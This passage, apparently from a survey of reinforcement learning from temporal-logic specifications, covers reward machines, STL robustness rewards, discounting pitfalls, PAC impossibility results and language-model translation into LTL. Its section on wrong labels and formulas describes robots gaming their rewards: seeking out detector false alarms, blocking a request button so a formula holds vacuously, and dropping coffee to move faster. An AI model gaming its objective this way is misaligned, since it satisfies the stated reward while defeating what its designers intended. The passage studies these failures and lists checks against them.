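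The paper's update rules also seem to fail when the order of events matters. For F(coffee ∧ F office), the monitor takes the smaller of the current coffee value and the highest office value *so far*, and keeps the largest result. If both values are either 0 or 1, a correct delivery scores 0 because the robot hasn't yet been to the office when it gets the coffee. Going to the office first and the coffee machine afterwards scores 1. This doesn't affect the paper's results because none of the formulas in its experiments requires one event to follow another.

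The best policy under a monitor's reward may also never finish the task. Suppose the value of "office" is x/4 and the weight is 1. A robot that reaches cell 3 and waits near it earns 0.75 per step, a discounted total of 7.5 with γ = 0.9, while entering the office earns 1 and ends the episode. Adalat and Belardinelli deduct 1 per step in most of their tasks, but the goal's weight in those tasks is at least 10, so waiting can still earn more than finishing.

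They compared the monitors with each environment's usual hand-written reward and with Boolean monitors. The table shows task completion averaged over all of training, so it reflects learning speed as well as the final policy.

| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean | Graded | Did the graded monitor use graded facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% | Yes |
| Cart-pole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% | Yes |
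| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% | Yes |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% | Yes |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% | Yes |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% | Yes |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% | Yes |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% | Yes |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% | No |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% | No |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% | No |
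| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% | No |

The graded monitor beat the Boolean one in every environment except Frozen Lake, but it did worse than the hand-written reward in nine of the twelve environments. In four grid worlds, the "graded" monitor used only true-or-false facts. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distances can mislead the agent on small grids by drawing it towards places that are close to the goal but full of obstacles.

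The largest gains, in Acrobot and Pendulum, are the hardest to interpret. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, the graded version added a reward for speed and raised the goal's weight from 10 to 50. In Pendulum, the Boolean version counted the pendulum as upright only if the cosine of its angle was exactly 1, which almost never happens with a continuous angle. Cart-pole and Bipedal Walker are fairer comparisons because both monitors had the same formulas and weights. The gains in those two were about 2 and 7 percentage points.

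### Reward machines for STL

Margins can also trigger the transitions of a reward machine. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) does this with short formulas, such as "another car stays too close for 10 steps". During an episode, the rest of the signal is unknown, so a monitor computes lower and upper bounds on the final robustness. The machine changes state when one of these bounds crosses a threshold.

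The first test was a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door. On a 12-by-12 grid, agents with a reward machine earned 0.98 on average, compared with 0.20 for agents without one. On a 7-by-7 grid, both earned 0.97. The formulas in this test contain no real margins, so the benefit came from the memory and intermediate rewards that any reward machine provides.

The cart-pole test made more use of STL. The cart had to visit a region on the left and then stay in one on the right. It earned 2 per step after reaching the left region and 10 per step in the right one. Some agents kept collecting the smaller reward instead of moving right. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues then added a formula that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row. With this formula, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, while without it some stayed near 800.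 They don't prove that such additions leave the best policy unchanged, and they leave potential-based shaping from STL to future work.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses the probability of satisfying an STL formula as its objective instead of expected robustness, because a few very good episodes can hide many violations in an average. For example, a policy with robustness 10 in a fifth of its episodes and −1 in the rest averages 1.2. This is higher than the average of a policy whose robustness is always 1, even though the first policy violates the formula in 80% of its episodes.

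Whenever a deadline starts, such as "return to the centre within 30 steps", their machine adds an entry with its own clock to a memory list. The agent sees this list, so it doesn't need to store all its past observations. The machine also converts the margin by which an inequality holds into a probability that the inequality is true. In one example, this probability is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.6 at a margin of 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. The machine spreads a total probability of 1 over the automaton's states and gives a reward proportional to the share in accepting states. A large margin can't make up for a violation, because probabilities stop at 1 and any probability that moves to a permanently failed state stays there.

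Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the agent can only get a return of 1 by earning the full reward at every step, which is impossible in a task such as "first A, then B", where the steps before B earn nothing. The result is therefore of limited use for tasks that take time to complete.

The experiments tested the machine on cart-pole and four simulated robot arms and hands, with the environments' own rewards removed. A position x had to go above 3 and then below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. In a harder version, x also had to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit. The other agents received robustness as their reward at every step and had either a record of up to 500 past observations or a neural network with memory.

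| | Without the deadline | With the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| STL reward machine | Satisfied the formula almost always, except in Fetch, one of the arm tasks | Near-optimal satisfaction rates |
| Agents paid by robustness | Worse, but competitive in Fetch | Much worse than without the deadline |

Bozkurt and colleagues also tried their machine with true-or-false facts. It satisfied the formulas about as often as the graded version, but usually by smaller margins. In these tasks, the memory probably accounts for most of the success, and the graded facts mainly add a safety margin. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also aims to cover all of STL, with a reward based on "spatiotemporal tubes", which are time-varying regions that the signal should stay inside.

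### Ranking the requirements

A formula for driving may combine a ban on crashes with a preference for smooth steering, and taking the minimum of their scores treats both alike. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) ranks the requirements instead. Its method, HPRS, puts safety first, then the target, such as completing a lap, and then comfort. Each safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The others score between 0 and 1 according to how close they are to holding, measured relative to the worst possible violation so that the scores don't depend on units.

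Let S be the product of the safety scores and T the score of the target. The potential of a state is

Φ(s) = (sum of safety scores) + S · T + S · T · (sum of comfort scores).

Suppose a car with one safety rule and one comfort rule has driven half a lap, with a comfort score of 0.8. Its potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 1.9, and a crash reduces it to 0. The ranking is not strict, however. If the car reaches 60% of the lap but its comfort score falls to 0.4, the potential drops to 1.84, so the agent loses reward even though it has made progress.

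Berducci and colleagues trained agents on five simulated tasks and compared HPRS with the hand-written reward, whole-episode robustness, window rewards and a weighted sum of the requirements. The table shows how often the final policies reached the target safely. For the weighted sum, it gives the result for the better of two sets of weights.

| Task | HPRS | Hand-written | Whole-episode robustness | Window rewards | Weighted sum |
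|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 73% | 74% | 32% | 0% | 75% |
| Following a car | 99% | 97% | 12% | 0% | 81% |
| Lunar Lander with an obstacle | 91% | 72% | 0% | 49% | 91% |
| Bipedal Walker | 96% | 99% | 45% | 0% | 43% |
| Bipedal Walker on rough ground | 85% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

HPRS was the only method that did well in every task, though it led by a large margin only on rough ground. The failures of whole-episode robustness fit the problem with minima. The lander trained with this reward stayed safe in 92% of episodes but never landed on the pad. Berducci and colleagues suggest that one dominant requirement masked the others. They implemented the competing methods themselves, so other implementations of those methods might do better. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) later extended the tests to eight tasks with up to seven requirements and ran the driving policies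 on physical model race cars.

HPRS is the only method in this section with a policy invariance result. The base reward is 1 for each step into a state that meets the target and 0 otherwise. HPRS adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and Berducci and colleagues state that in episodes without discounting this preserves the optimal policy for the base reward. Safety affects the base reward only because a violation ends the episode. The base reward does not include comfort, so if the result holds, comfort requirements can't make a smooth lap better than a jerky one.

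In training, however, the comfort requirements changed the driving considerably. The car's controls were smooth 70% of the time, up from 32%, and it stayed below the maximum speed 99% of the time, up from 36%. It also fell below the minimum speed more often. The base reward is the same for a smooth lap and a jerky one, so the potential may only have influenced which of many equally good policies the agent learned.

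The training set-up may also have changed the objective. Berducci and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 but left it out of the shaping reward, so the potentials don't fully cancel. The agent in effect receives 1% of the potential of every state it visits as extra reward, including the part for comfort. Their definition also doesn't set the potential of final states to zero, so an agent can gain by ending the episode in a comfortable state. Either departure from standard potential-based shaping can change which policy is best.

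*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) removes safety from the potential and treats it as a constraint, so the potential covers only target and comfort. The paper states that shaping does not change which policy is best among those that meet the safety constraints.

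## Why maximising discounted reward can fail the formula

When the formula is the only objective, the best policy is the one most likely to satisfy it. Discounted reward also depends on speed, so maximising it can lead to a different policy. With γ = 0.9, a 70% chance of immediate delivery is worth more to the corridor robot than a certain delivery in six moves. Raising γ to 0.99 corrects this, since the certain delivery is then worth 0.951. But no single value of γ is high enough for every environment.

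Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. A safe route always gets there, while a risky route gets there in 2 steps half the time and otherwise wrecks the robot.

| | Risky, 2 steps | Safe, 20 steps | Safe, 71 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the goal | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Return with γ = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.0006 |
| Return with γ = 0.99 | 0.4950 | 0.826 | 0.4948 |

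With γ = 0.9, the risky route earns more discounted reward than both safe ones. With γ = 0.99, the 20-step safe route earns more than the risky one, but a safe route of 71 steps or more earns less. With γ = 0.999, a safe route earns more than the risky one if it takes at most 694 steps.

A designer who knew how long each route takes could choose γ to suit, but in reinforcement learning that time can depend on transition probabilities the agent doesn't know. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example with two actions. One reaches the goal at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise never reaches it. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability ε at each step. Waiting always succeeds in the end, so it is the best policy for "eventually reach the goal". But if the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal, waiting has the higher return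 only if ε is above (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.0101 for γ = 0.99. The map doesn't show ε, so the designer can't use it to choose γ.

A cleverer reward doesn't solve the problem. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for "eventually reach the goal" there is an environment in which every discounted reward favours the wrong policy for some transition probabilities. This includes rewards that depend on the whole history. The proof goes roughly as follows:

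1. Let one action lead straight to the goal and another to a waiting room with no exit. A correct reward must give the first action a higher return, by some margin.
2. Because of discounting, everything that happens after some step t is worth less than half of that margin.
3. Now change the probabilities slightly. The first action occasionally fails for good. The waiting room gets an exit to the goal, which opens so rarely that the agent is almost certainly still waiting at step t.
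4. Only the second action now reaches the goal with certainty. But the returns have hardly changed, so the reward still favours the first.

A small change to the argument gives the same result for safety formulas.

A fixed deadline removes the difficulty. If the formula only concerns the first H steps, the designer can give a reward of 1 at step H if the formula holds and 0 otherwise. Discounting then reduces the reward for every success equally, so the policy with the highest return is the one most likely to satisfy the formula. With H = 20, the 20-step route has a higher return than the risky one for every γ. However, the agent gets no feedback before the deadline.

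### Acceptance without an end

Some tasks have no natural deadline, such as G F door, which requires the robot to keep returning to the door. An automaton for finite sequences accepts a sequence if it ends in an accepting state. An infinite sequence has no final state, so a Büchi automaton accepts it if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Many papers mark transitions rather than states as accepting, which works the same way.

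Suppose a robot has to patrol between the coffee machine and the office forever. The automaton needs two states, "coffee next" and "office next", and its accepting transition goes from "office next" back to "coffee next". A robot that stops after a million rounds takes this transition only a million times, so it fails the formula.

Büchi automata can track every ω-regular property, a class that includes all LTL formulas and some properties LTL can't express. For some formulas, such as F G door ("eventually stay at the door forever"), the automaton must be nondeterministic. At some step it has to move to a second state, and it can then accept only if the robot stays at the door from that point on. In the product MDP, the agent chooses when to make this move, using an extra action.

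This works only if the agent can guess well without seeing the future. If the automaton required it to predict a coin toss, for example, the agent would fail half of the time on a formula it could have satisfied. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) uses automata that are "good for MDPs", meaning that in every MDP the highest probability of acceptance equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes its objectives with the same kind of automaton.

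If the agent only has to satisfy an ω-regular formula, there is always a best policy that needs only finite memory. Zeitler and colleagues used a looping example to show that this is no longer guaranteed when the agent must also maximise a task reward.

### Why the obvious rewards fail

The obvious scheme of giving a reward of 1 for every accepting transition fails even without discounting, because it favours policies that take accepting transitions more often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that takes an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of taking them at every step and a 0.5 probability of never taking any. The first policy is certain to satisfy the formula, but its average reward per step is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the second.

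An earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues (2014) used deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets of states, each with a good set and a bad set. It accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. The method gave each pair its own reward function, positive for the good set and negative for the bad one.

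Hahn and colleagues found a counterexample with four cells. The robot must settle forever in either of two target cells and never enter a forbidden one. From the start, "go" leads to one target or the other at random, so going once and then resting always satisfies the formula. But each reward function counts only one of the targets. A robot that lands in the other therefore moves on, and may enter the forbidden cell. If each move is equally likely to go either way, the best policy under either reward function satisfies the formula only two-thirds of the time.

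### Rewards that are correct above a threshold

Hahn and colleagues' own scheme adds a new target state to the product MDP. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to the target with probability 1 − ζ and carries on as usual with probability ζ. The agent gets an undiscounted reward only for reaching the target. An agent that keeps taking accepting transitions forever is certain to reach it, but one that stops after k of them still reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, so it can be rewarded even though its run isn't accepting.

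Suppose one policy passes the door ten times and then always breaks down, so it satisfies G F door with probability 0. A second policy breaks down immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the door forever, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. With ζ = 0.5, the first policy reaches the target with probability 0.999 and wrongly ranks above the second, which reaches it with probability 0.9. With ζ = 0.9, the first policy's probability falls to 0.651, and the second policy correctly ranks higher.

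Hahn and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for every finite environment. Above it, any policy that maximises the chance of reaching the target also maximises the chance of satisfying the formula. According to their proof, it is enough that

(1 − ζ) · f < δ,

where f is the highest expected number of accepting transitions that any policy takes before it settles into its long-run pattern, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. In the example f is 10 and δ is 0.9, so any ζ above 0.91 will do. In an unknown environment the designer knows neither number. The exception is a formula that some policy can satisfy with certainty, for which every ζ between 0 and 1 works.

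The scheme was tested with Q-learning on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states, and a model checker confirmed the satisfaction probabilities. In 19 of the models the best probability was 1, so any ζ would have worked in theory, but the value still mattered in practice. In one model, the agent had to choose between a chain full of accepting transitions that led to a dead end and a chain with none that led to success. With a low ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains equally after 20,000 episodes, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half of the time. The success rate rose to 100% only as ζ approached 1.

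A high ζ makes the reward rare, since with ζ = 0.999 the agent takes 1,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the target. Hahn and colleagues' 2020 paper therefore gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition and still ends the episode with probability 1 − ζ each time. The expected total is the probability of reaching the target divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Equivalently, the episode can continue, with rewards of 1, ζ, ζ² and so on for successive accepting transitions and no discounting between them. In the two-route example, if the goal counts as accepting forever, the safe route is worth 1/(1 − ζ) and the risky one half that, however long the safe route is.

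*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications Using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses two discount factors. As Alur and colleagues describe the scheme, the agent earns 1 − γ₁ in accepting states and nothing elsewhere, and the discount factor is γ₁ in accepting states and a larger γ₂ elsewhere. An agent that stays in accepting states forever earns a total of 1. With γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.999, a policy that starts in an accepting state and returns to one every ten steps earns 0.925. A policy that has a 0.5 probability of accepting at every step, and otherwise never accepts, earns only 0.5, so the scheme ranks these two policies correctly.

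The guarantee again holds only above a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities. Both discount factors are below 1, so delay still reduces the discounted reward. With γ₂ = 0.99, the 71-step safe route yields less than the risky one. In practice, designers choose a value close to 1 and hope it is high enough.

### Translating formulas into average reward

Average reward, the long-run reward per step, does not penalise delay. For "eventually reach the goal", a reward machine can give 1 at every step after the robot gets there. The average is then 1 for a safe route of any length and 0.5 for the risky one, equal to their probabilities of success. Alur and colleagues prove that a machine of this kind exists for every formula that expresses only "eventually reach" or "always avoid".

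They also prove that it doesn't extend to G F door if the machine's only input is labels. G F door requires the robot to visit the door infinitely often, but the visits can be a million steps apart, and such rare visits barely change the average. A policy that brings the robot to the door permanently with probability slightly below 1 therefore has a higher average than one that is certain to keep returning but does so rarely. They leave open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do better.

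*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) shows that every ω-regular formula can be translated into an average-reward objective that preserves optimality, using a reward machine with memory. The paper illustrates the need for memory with a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits once can get the same average reward as one that never visits, because they make the same moves for the rest of time.

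Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. A program searches for sets of product states in which the agent can satisfy the formula by staying forever and following one prescribed action per state. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent does this, and no reward from then on if it deviates. Without the prescribed actions, the machine would reward a robot merely for being able to keep returning to the door, so a robot standing idle in the corridor would get as much reward as one on patrol.

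If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records every transition observed so far and updates its list of good sets. An agent that has deviated can earn rewards again after it discovers a new transition. Keeping this record makes the machine exponentially large. The five-cell corridor with two actions has 50 conceivable transitions even before adding the automaton, so there are 2^50 possible records, about a million billion. Le and colleagues note that a designer who knows the possible transitions needs only a machine the size of the formula's automaton.

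The translation has no parameter to tune, and a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. The remaining problem is to learn from average reward. Most convergence proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, but a reward machine often can't return to an earlier state, for example once the car has visited the petrol station. Le and colleagues prove convergence without this assumption. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with increasing accuracy, using γ = 1 − 1/k in round k. In the example of the two routes, if each round is solved exactly, the algorithm chooses the 71-step safe route from round 101 onwards. With probability 1, there is some round after which every policy the algorithm produces is optimal, but the agent can't tell when it has reached that round.

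### What an agent can learn from a finite number of steps

With a stronger guarantee, the designer would know when to stop training. The standard one is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must produce a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps this takes may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on its unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for discounted reward.

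*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has such an algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that whether it holds can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. "Coffee now and at the next step" and "reach the office within 100 steps" are finitary, but "eventually reach the office" and "never cross a wet floor" are not.

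The proof uses two environments that look the same at first. Imagine a robot in front of two jammed doors, one leading to the office and the other to a pit it can't leave. Each attempt opens the chosen door with probability p. In the second environment the office and the pit have changed places. Until a door opens, the robot has no evidence about which environment it is in, and a policy that is good in one is bad in the other. It therefore needs at least

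N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For δ = 0.1 this is 16 attempts if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of attempts fixed in advance is always enough.

Discounted reward avoids this problem because it barely penalises the mistake. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.001, even the correct door is worth only 0.0099, so a robot that chooses the pit loses almost no discounted reward. The PAC guarantee for discounted reward holds, but it gives little assurance that the robot will ever reach the office.

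Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every formula that isn't finitary. For each one, they find a loop that gives one verdict if the agent repeats it forever, but after any number of repetitions the agent could still reverse that verdict by continuing differently. They build the two environments around this loop. They also ran several published algorithms on a version of the two-door problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

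Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety formulas have no PAC algorithm, using the fact that tiny changes in probability can reverse which policy is best. Suppose a robot must stay dry forever and can live in either of two rooms. One never floods, and the other floods with probability one in a million at each step. The second room is certain to flood eventually, so the robot satisfies the formula with probability 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. Swapping the rooms would reverse these probabilities, yet a robot that watches for a thousand steps will almost certainly see no difference. With a reward of 1 per dry step and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted rewards for the two rooms differ only slightly, at 100 and 99.99.

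Average reward can express "always dry" exactly, so it has no PAC algorithm either. The translation by Le and colleagues is consistent with these results because it preserves the best policy but moves the difficulty to learning average reward.

### Ways round the negative results

Adding a deadline makes a formula finitary. "Eventually" becomes "within H steps", and the agent can learn a policy for it with a PAC guarantee. But the designer has to choose H, and with a deadline of 10 steps, the risky route is the best policy.

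Knowing more about the environment also helps. In the two-door example, if the designer knows that p is at least 0.01, then 161 attempts are enough for δ = 0.1. A map of which transitions are possible would settle the matter without any attempts. Jothimurugan and colleagues, in their 2025 survey of the theory, list PAC results under four such assumptions:

- a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities
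- a known mixing time, which is roughly how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour
- a known map of the possible transitions
- a probabilistic bound on the length of runs.

Some algorithms instead give the best guarantee they can within a time budget. Yang and colleagues describe one that returns both a policy and an ε for it. In a difficult environment, ε can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

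Another option is to change the meaning of the formula, for example to a discounted version of LTL in which early events count more. The agent can then learn from discounted reward, but it no longer maximises the probability of satisfying the original formula. Eventual discounting, which discounts only positive rewards, is closer to the original. Jothimurugan and colleagues write that it preserves optimal behaviour, but Le and colleagues object that this generally requires a suitable discount factor, which the designer can't choose without knowing the transition probabilities. The objection seems right, because the method closely resembles Hahn and colleagues' 2020 scheme, which has the same limitation.

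All the negative results concern the worst case over all environments. Alur and colleagues point out that existing algorithms work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible. The practical evidence is narrow, though. Brindise and colleagues observe that LTL synthesis is typically applied only to simple tasks, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles.

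## Wrong labels and wrong formulas

A reward derived from a formula depends on the formula and on the labels that record what is true at each step. If either is wrong, the agent can learn an optimal policy for its reward and still do the wrong thing. More training doesn't help, because no other policy earns more reward.

### One false detection

The corridor automaton has no transition from "coffee" back to "no coffee", so later readings can't correct a false detection. Suppose the robot is in cell 1, on its way to the machine, and its camera detector wrongly labels a brown cup on a desk as coffee. The automaton moves to "coffee", and the robot turns round and goes to the office empty-handed. If the detector gives a false alarm on just 1% of steps, a robot that wanders for 100 steps before it reaches the machine has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

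If the same detector also determines the reward, the robot can learn to seek out false alarms. Suppose the camera always misreads cell 3 as coffee. Walking straight to the office then takes two moves and returns 0.9, compared with 0.590 for a real delivery. Even if the camera misreads cell 3 on only a fraction p of visits, the robot can pace between cells 2 and 3 until a misreading occurs and then enter the office. With γ = 0.9, this is better than fetching coffee if p is above about 0.27. The robot can find this policy by trial and error, without understanding cameras, because the policy yields a higher return.

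### Tracking progress with unreliable detectors

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied a milder case. Their agents received the true rewards during training, so a false detection earned no reward. The detector affected only the agent's estimate of which state the reward machine was in. The researchers prove that, in this setting, the choice of detector does not change which behaviour is optimal, but in their experiments it greatly affected what the agents learned.

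They compared three ways of estimating the machine's state:

- The naive method takes the detector's most likely reading as fact.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every reading as new evidence.
- Temporal dependency modelling estimates the machine's state from the whole history, so it can allow for repeated readings of the same thing.

| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal modelling |
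|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up gold and take it to a depot | Digs up fool's gold nearby and leaves | Digs in the same cell again and again | Digs in several cells |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Make sure three kitchen chores are done, then leave | Does the chores | Wanders about outside the kitchen | Does the chores |

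The naive agent reverses because its camera only faces forwards. It can't see the light when it reverses, and the light is red less than half the time, so it always guesses that it has done nothing wrong. In the gold task, independent updating goes wrong at a cell that the agent thinks has a 0.3 chance of holding gold. The estimate rises to 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten, although the cell either holds gold or doesn't. The kitchen agent makes the same error. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of already being done, but after ten steps outside the door the agent puts that chance at 98%. The naive agent gets the kitchen right only by luck. It assumes that no chore is done because one in three is less than a half.

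Temporal modelling did almost as well as an agent with the true labels in every task, but outside the simple gold task it needed a network trained on 2,000 episodes with the true machine states, and that network works for only one machine. In another task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and all three methods succeeded. The detector's output was uncertain only near the distance that counted as touching, so the agents could drive closer. With true rewards, an agent can learn to avoid the states where its detector makes errors.

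### Learning the machine from noisy labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* addresses a harder problem, in which the agent must learn the reward machine itself from unreliable sensors. In one of its examples, a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, but the probability that an alarm means coffee is only 0.65. The grid has 108 cells and two coffee machines, so a robot that visits every cell once can expect 1.98 correct alarms and 1.06 false ones.

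The paper's method, Prob-IRM, uses independent belief updating, so it has the weakness described above. If the robot stays where the alarm went off, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96 over the next two steps. The agent's reward is any increase in its belief that the task is complete, minus any increase in its belief that it has failed, so in principle it could gain reward by waiting in a place that the sensor misreads. The paper reports little effect in practice. One safeguard may be that the method learns a new machine when the beliefs too often disagree with reports of whether each episode ended in success, which it assumes are reliable.

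In the main experiments, a detection was correct with probability 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8, depending on the noise level. The noise affected only the sensors for the first event the task required.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Machine learner that trusts every reading | Recurrent network without a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | Solved at all levels | Good only without noise | Never reliable |
| Deliver coffee and mail | Solved at all levels | Good only without noise | Failed |
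| Visit A, B, C and D in order | Solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Good only without noise | Failed |
| Touch three coloured balls (two versions) | Solved at all levels | Good only without noise | Slower |
| Touch four coloured balls in order | Solved at all levels | Failed even without noise | No progress |

At the 0.8 level, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, worse on four and much worse on five, because error-free recordings become exponentially rarer as sequences get longer.

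When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than a correct handwritten one. At every step, the handwritten machine wrongly added a little to the probability that the robot had both fetched the coffee and reached the office, and this ended episodes too early. In the learned machine, that probability grew more slowly. So if the labels are wrong, the correct machine may not be the best one to train with.

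### Formulas that hold without the intended result

Even with perfect labels, a formula may accept behaviour that nobody wants. The formula G(request → F answer), "every request is eventually answered", is true of any sequence without requests, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Suppose people order coffee by pressing a button, and the robot fulfils each order with probability 0.99. Over ten orders, it satisfies the formula with probability 0.904. A robot that blocks the button so that nobody can press it satisfies the formula with certainty. If the objective is the probability of satisfying the formula, blocking the button is optimal. AI researchers call this specification gaming, where the agent achieves the stated objective but not the result the designer intended.

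The rule G ¬wet has a similar weakness, since a robot that stands still on a dry spot never crosses a wet floor. Combining the rule with the delivery formula solves this, but the delivery formula has a gap of its own. F(coffee ∧ F office) requires the robot to visit the machine and later the office, but not to keep hold of the coffee in between. If the robot moves faster without a full cup, its best policy is to drop it. The formula

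F(coffee ∧ (holding U office))

closes the gap, but it needs a sensor for "holding", which may also be wrong.

A formula can also be impossible to satisfy. Some formulas are contradictory, such as F coffee ∧ G ¬coffee, which no sequence satisfies. Others are consistent but can't be satisfied in a particular environment. If the cleaner mops cell 2 while the robot is at the coffee machine, and there is no side passage, the robot can't both deliver the coffee and stay dry. Every policy then satisfies the combined formula with probability zero, so every policy is optimal, including one that sends the robot onto the wet floor. The reward stays at zero throughout training, just as it does early on in a task with sparse rewards, so the designer can't tell from the learning curve whether to train for longer or change the formula.

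### Checks before and after training

Designers can catch many of these errors with fairly simple checks:

- *Contradictions and trivial formulas.* A program builds the formula's automaton and looks for any accepted sequence. If there is none, the formula is contradictory. If there is none for the formula's negation, every sequence satisfies the formula and the reward teaches nothing.
- *Impossible tasks.* The same search in the product MDP finds the conflict over the wet floor. It requires a map of the possible transitions.
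- *Vacuity.* The designer replaces part of the formula with "false" and tests whether the agent's runs still satisfy it. Replacing "answer" turns G(request → F answer) into G ¬request. If the runs satisfy this too, the agent never answered a request because it never received one.
- *Listing accepted sequences.* For F coffee ∧ F office, a list of the shortest accepted sequences includes {office}, {coffee}, which shows that the formula allows the wrong order.
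- *Known good and bad runs.* The designer tests the formula on runs whose correct verdict is already clear.

The last check depends on the choice of runs. The coffee formulas with and without nesting both accept the six-move delivery and reject a robot that never moves. Only a run that goes to the office first and then to the machine distinguishes them. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) introduces a benchmark for this kind of test, VLTL-Bench, which supplies satisfying and violating sequences along with its formulas.

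### Formulas translated from ordinary language

Experts have traditionally written these formulas and machines by hand. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes this work as labour-intensive and prone to errors that can lead to unintended behaviour. Most users don't have the expertise to do it, so researchers increasingly use language models to translate ordinary sentences into temporal logic.

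Three papers from 2026 measured how often the resulting formula has the right meaning, a stricter test than whether it is well-formed. *LTLGuard* adds symbolic checks to small open models. *NeuroNL2LTL* combines a neural translator with grammar rules and automatic repair. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, by Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, tests larger commercial models. The three tests differ in difficulty, so the figures are comparable only within a test.

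| Test | Translator | Well-formed | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B alone | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with the added checks | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | The paper's own system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | GPT-5.5, given a few examples | – | 66.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, given a few examples | – | 69.0% |

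The automatic checks for contradictions and trivial formulas miss most of these errors. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* test, 86.2% of the outputs were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. At least 58% of the outputs passed every check but were wrong.

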